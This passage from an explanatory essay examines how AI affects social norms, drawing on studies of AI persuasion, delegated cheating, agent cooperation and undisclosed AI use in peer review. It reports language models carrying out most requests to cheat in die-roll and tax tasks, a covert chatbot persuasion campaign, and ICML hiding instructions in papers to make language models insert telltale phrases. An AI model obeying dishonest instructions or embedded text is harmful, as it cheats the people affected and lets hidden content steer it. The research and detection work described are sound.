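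Other results are more reassuring. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label naming the author as AI or human believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive or accurate they found the message. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels did lower perceived accuracy in a representative British sample, but had limited wider effects. People also may not be very suspicious of unlabeled messages. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that readers form overly positive impressions of people from their messages, despite the wide use of AI.

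The persuasion results are less reassuring for norms than for policy debates. An argument can be equally good whoever wrote it, but a promise to deal honestly is worth something only if a real person made it. Most of these experiments also tested explicit labels, so they don't show how much general suspicion has reduced trust in genuine messages.

Suspicion can also protect cheats. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the "liars' dividend", in which people dismiss real evidence against them as AI-generated. A trader filmed pressing on the scales could call the video a fake, and neighbours who were unsure might not shun him. The report described evidence about real campaigns as sparse at the time.

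### Control, belief and duration

Whoever controls a popular chatbot may have little power to shift a population's beliefs covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

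The hidden campaign failed mainly because it had too few chances to bring up its subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people it targeted never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But Velez and colleagues measured people's own opinions, not what they thought others believed. A passing remark that most people now do something is easier to fit into a conversation than an argument. If a norm is already close to its tipping point, a shift of one point could also be enough to start a collapse. In the market above, with a standard deviation of 12 instead of 10, a single invented cheat would do so.

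Controlling writing tools may give more influence than controlling conversation, because the tools affect everyone who reads the result. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used the measured slant of one model's edits in simulations on real social networks. As more simulated users let the model edit their posts, average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the model's slant. Real readers might discount what they read or hear other views elsewhere.

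The effects of persuasion seem to fade slowly. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 in three weeks. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a six-minute conversation that moderated some Americans' views on aid to Ukraine and still had a weaker effect a month later.

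A false belief about whether others follow a norm has to last only until people act on it, because their conduct then makes it true. A short campaign can therefore, in principle, restore a norm as well as end one, though restoring one usually means convincing far more people. But those restoring a norm have one advantage, which is that they can let everyone check their evidence. For example, a market association could publish its members' answers under their names, and any trader who doubted the count could ask them in person.

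## What happens to norms when AI agents act among people?

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people with little supervision, now do some things that norms govern, such as selling goods and reviewing research. When a trader's agent delivers less than the buyers paid for, buyers lose as much confidence as if the trader had done it. Agents can therefore push a norm past its tipping point or help restore it. The outcome depends mostly on how agents behave by default, whether other people can observe what they do, and who is held responsible for it.

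Suppose agents run 40 of the market's 100 stalls. If they always give short weight, honest trade can't survive, because it needs more than two-thirds of partners to be honest. If they always give full weight, only 28 of the other 60 traders have to change together to restore honest trade, instead of 68 of 100. But until that happens, the agents' owners lose money to cheats, so they have a reason to change how the agents trade.

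### Why people cheat more through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid 597 people one cent for each spot reported across ten private die rolls. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them.

| How participants reported | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
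| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't. As in the die-roll experiments described earlier, fear of being cheated can't be the cause.

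In the market, this would weaken traders' reluctance to cheat an honest partner. If that reluctance falls from 1.5 to 1.25 when an agent does the weighing, traders will be honest only if they expect 80% of their partners to be honest, instead of 67%. If it falls below 1, they will cheat no matter how many honest partners they expect. Their values need not have changed, since the same traders might still refuse to cheat if they did the weighing themselves.

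Machines also follow dishonest instructions more readily than people do. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the agent was a person or a machine. Human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax.

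Suppose eight of the 100 traders ask an assistant to give short weight. Human assistants would carry out two or three of these requests, and the models would carry out five to eight. In the market where four invented cheats were enough to end honest trade, two or three real cheats would do little harm, but five would start a collapse.

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each user's instructions reduced cheating the most. General reminders about fairness are easier to apply to every task but worked less well.

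Delegation can also make people more cooperative. In experiments that Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published in 2019, people who programmed a vehicle in advance cooperated more than people who made each decision as it arose. Writing a general rule may make people think less about the immediate gain. The design of the instructions therefore seems to matter more than delegation itself.

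### Conventions among language models

Agents that deal mostly with one another may develop conventions of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model in a group and paired them at random. Each copy in a pair chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five encounters. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter.

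The researchers then added copies that always chose a different letter. In the similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (a single copy in a group of 48) to 67%. With one model, the group abandoned some conventions without any committed copies.

The share varied because groups favored some letters over others, even when a copy with no experience had no preference. After a few mixed results, copies began to lean towards one letter, and a convention based on that letter was much harder to overturn. A developer who tested one copy at a time would miss this group preference.

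Critics have suggested that the models might have read about such experiments during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers this objection. Copying human results would not easily explain a range from 2% to 67%. But the letters were all equally good, so the experiment provides little evidence about norms that require sacrifice to keep.

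### Do agents cooperate with one another?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. In single games, all but the oldest model almost always defected. The study then added arrangements that can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

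| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with long records of past dealings | 23% |
| New partners each round, with only the partner's own record | 32% |
| The same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Reputation worked badly because the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. More information reduced cooperation, and *The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise reports that longer memories erode cooperation among such agents. Norms that depend on reputation among strangers may therefore be harder for agents to keep than for people.

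The models were told to be selfish, so their defection doesn't show what they would do with other instructions. More surprisingly, two of them also had trouble in a stag hunt, where selfishness doesn't prevent cooperation. Evidently, AI agents can also fall into coordination failures.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each told an agent to act either selfishly or for the group. Users who did badly tended to copy the model and instructions of users who did better.

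| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs enough contributors | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

When groups are small, a few consist entirely of agents instructed to act for the group, and these do so well that other users copy the instruction. If half the users choose that instruction, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such agents, but only about one in 18 billion billion groups of 64 will. The users who prosper in large groups are therefore nearly always the selfish ones.

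The shared-fund game is a social dilemma for selfish agents, so this collapse is not strictly a coordination failure there. The game also assumes that users care only about payoffs and that agents can't identify or talk to one another. Still, the collapse suggests that agents who keep a norm in small groups may abandon it when hundreds of them share a resource.

### Groups of people and agents

Simple bots can help people coordinate. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported an experiment in which 4,000 people, playing in networks of 20, each had to pick a colour that none of their neighbours had. Adding three bots that held central positions and occasionally chose at random cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. The random choices got groups out of dead ends, much as occasional errors kept Granovetter's cascades going. But everyone in the game wanted the same result,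 so nobody had to be persuaded to give up an advantage.

People seem to respond to an agent's conduct much as they do to a person's. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one programmed player played ten rounds of a public goods game. The programmed player always contributed, contributed if others did, or never contributed, and the researchers told some groups it was a person and others it was an AI. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label did not, although the researchers had expected the AI label to reduce cooperation.

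If this holds more widely, agents count towards people's thresholds whether or not people know that they are agents. But the players saw only the group's total contribution. A trader who could see that only the agents were cheating might still trust the human traders.

### Undisclosed AI use in peer review

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers, provides good data on a norm that AI has put under strain. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using language models. In 2026, it assigned each reviewer one of two rules. The strict rule kept the ban. The permissive rule let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to follow the strict one.

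In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,486 participants anonymously and ran a sample of reviews through an AI-text detector.

| Measure | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who admitted a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that the detector classed as human-written | 52% | 37% |

The detector makes mistakes, but even the survey suggests that more than a fifth of reviewers broke a ban they had agreed to.

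Reviewers disagreed about the ban, so this is not a coordination failure, which would require that nearly all of them wanted the ban and broke it only because they thought others were breaking it. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 74 past reviewers in which about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. When the conference asked nearly 17,000 reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive rule and the rest would accept either.

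Circumstances had changed too. Submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and reviewers who admitted inappropriate use commonly blamed their workload or unclear rules. Kim and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer a different policy if reviewers didn't fully comply, and only 29 of 723 clearly said they would. But someone can prefer a rule and still break it when others do. Kim and colleagues did not ask how many colleagues people thought were breaking the rules, so expectations about others' behavior may still have played some part.

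A narrower norm, that reviewers should judge papers themselves, has wider support, yet 15% of reviewers under the permissive rule had a model identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. A coordination failure is more plausible here. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found a similar pattern in another field, where reviewers disagreed about embracing AI but broadly agreed on punishing clear misconduct.

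It is also unclear how much the ban protects. When the conference randomly moved some papers to the strict rule, 27.0% were accepted, compared with 26.5% of those left under the permissive one. Because many reviewers broke the rules, these figures compare the two policies rather than reviews written with and without AI.

ICML built reciprocity into the ban. Authors who wanted their papers reviewed without AI had to be willing to review without it too, and reviewers saw this as fair. But ICML kept each person's choice private, so reviewers couldn't see which colleagues had made the same commitment.

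### Undisclosed AI use in coursework

Coursework provides better evidence of what people think others do. The Hechinger Report describes a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in which 60% said they used AI, while 90% believed the average student did. Either students overestimate how much others use AI or they underreport their own use.

Publishing how many people break a norm can help restore it, but only if the number is low enough. Suppose a student would work without AI unless three-quarters of classmates used it, and now uses it because they seem to have passed that point. Learning that the true figure is 60% could persuade the student to stop, while learning that it is 90% would confirm the student's fears.

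The researchers suspect that students understate their AI use out of shame. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to laziness. Students may expect nearly everyone to use AI and still expect disapproval if they admit to it. If they follow what others do rather than what others approve of, as participants did in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment, disapproval may lead more of them to hide their AI use than to avoid it.

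But the survey did not ask specifically about cheating. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that they asked a very general question about use, which would include uses that teachers allow. A survey at the University of Bergen by Lavik, Ness and colleagues found that students took a principled stance on AI in academic work. That finding is compatible with a coordination failure, but the main question is whether students would give up forbidden uses if their classmates did.

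### Promises that depend on other promises

Agents could also help restore a norm by making promises that people can't easily make, such as "I will comply if enough others do". The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out the basic idea in 2004. Players submit programs that act for them, and each program can read the others' code before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player can gain by changing only their own.

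Suppose two traders each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, give full weight. Otherwise, give short weight." Both give full weight and each earn 3. A trader who instead submits a program that always cheats gets short weight in return and earns 1. Honest trade is an equilibrium even if neither trader minds cheating, so this method could work where values have changed and reassurance would fail.

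The condition is essential because, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

A program that looks for an exact copy of itself will reject an equally cooperative program with one extra comma. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Such proofs are hard to find for complicated programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which reading opponents' code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models can interpret one another's programs more flexibly, but their interpretations are less certain than proofs.

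These promises also leave the bad equilibrium in place, so the traders now face a coordination problem instead of a social dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that players can still reach any equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore each other. If everyone submits a program that always cheats, nobody gains by changing theirs alone.

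That problem is easier to solve if joining early is safe. Suppose each trader's agent promises to give full weight to everyone who has made the same promise, but only once 68 traders have made it. Traders who join early risk nothing, because their agents keep giving short weight until then.

Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators that work in a similar way. A mediator can cooperate for the players if all of them hand over their decisions to it, and defect if only some do. In a mixed population, the mediators achieved 70% of the possible gain from cooperation, and they achieved all of it when the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned most. But every player could see the mediator's full plan and rely on it. Real traders would need the same assurance about one another's agents. They could also use the same kind of promise to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

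### Who answers for an agent?

Authors can't easily tell whether a language model wrote a review. ICML therefore hid instructions in the papers under review for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 506 reviewers who had broken the strict rule on LLM use, and that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of them. If the survey's 22.5% violation rate holds for all reviewers under that rule, the hidden instructions caught only about one in five offenders. They will probably catch fewer now that reviewers know about them.

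People can hold someone responsible for a result even when they can't see whether that person used AI. Under both ICML rules, reviewers are responsible for everything in their reviews. ICLR, another AI conference, applies the same principle and requires people to disclose their use of language models. This responsibility could restore some of the reluctance to cheat that delegation removes, because a trader who has to compensate buyers for every short bag gains nothing by giving an AI vague instructions.

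Who can see an agent's record also matters. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. If only owners can see these records, companies that sell agents may end up competing to offer the ones that cheat best. But dishonest agents will have trouble finding anyone to trade with if trading partners can see the records too.
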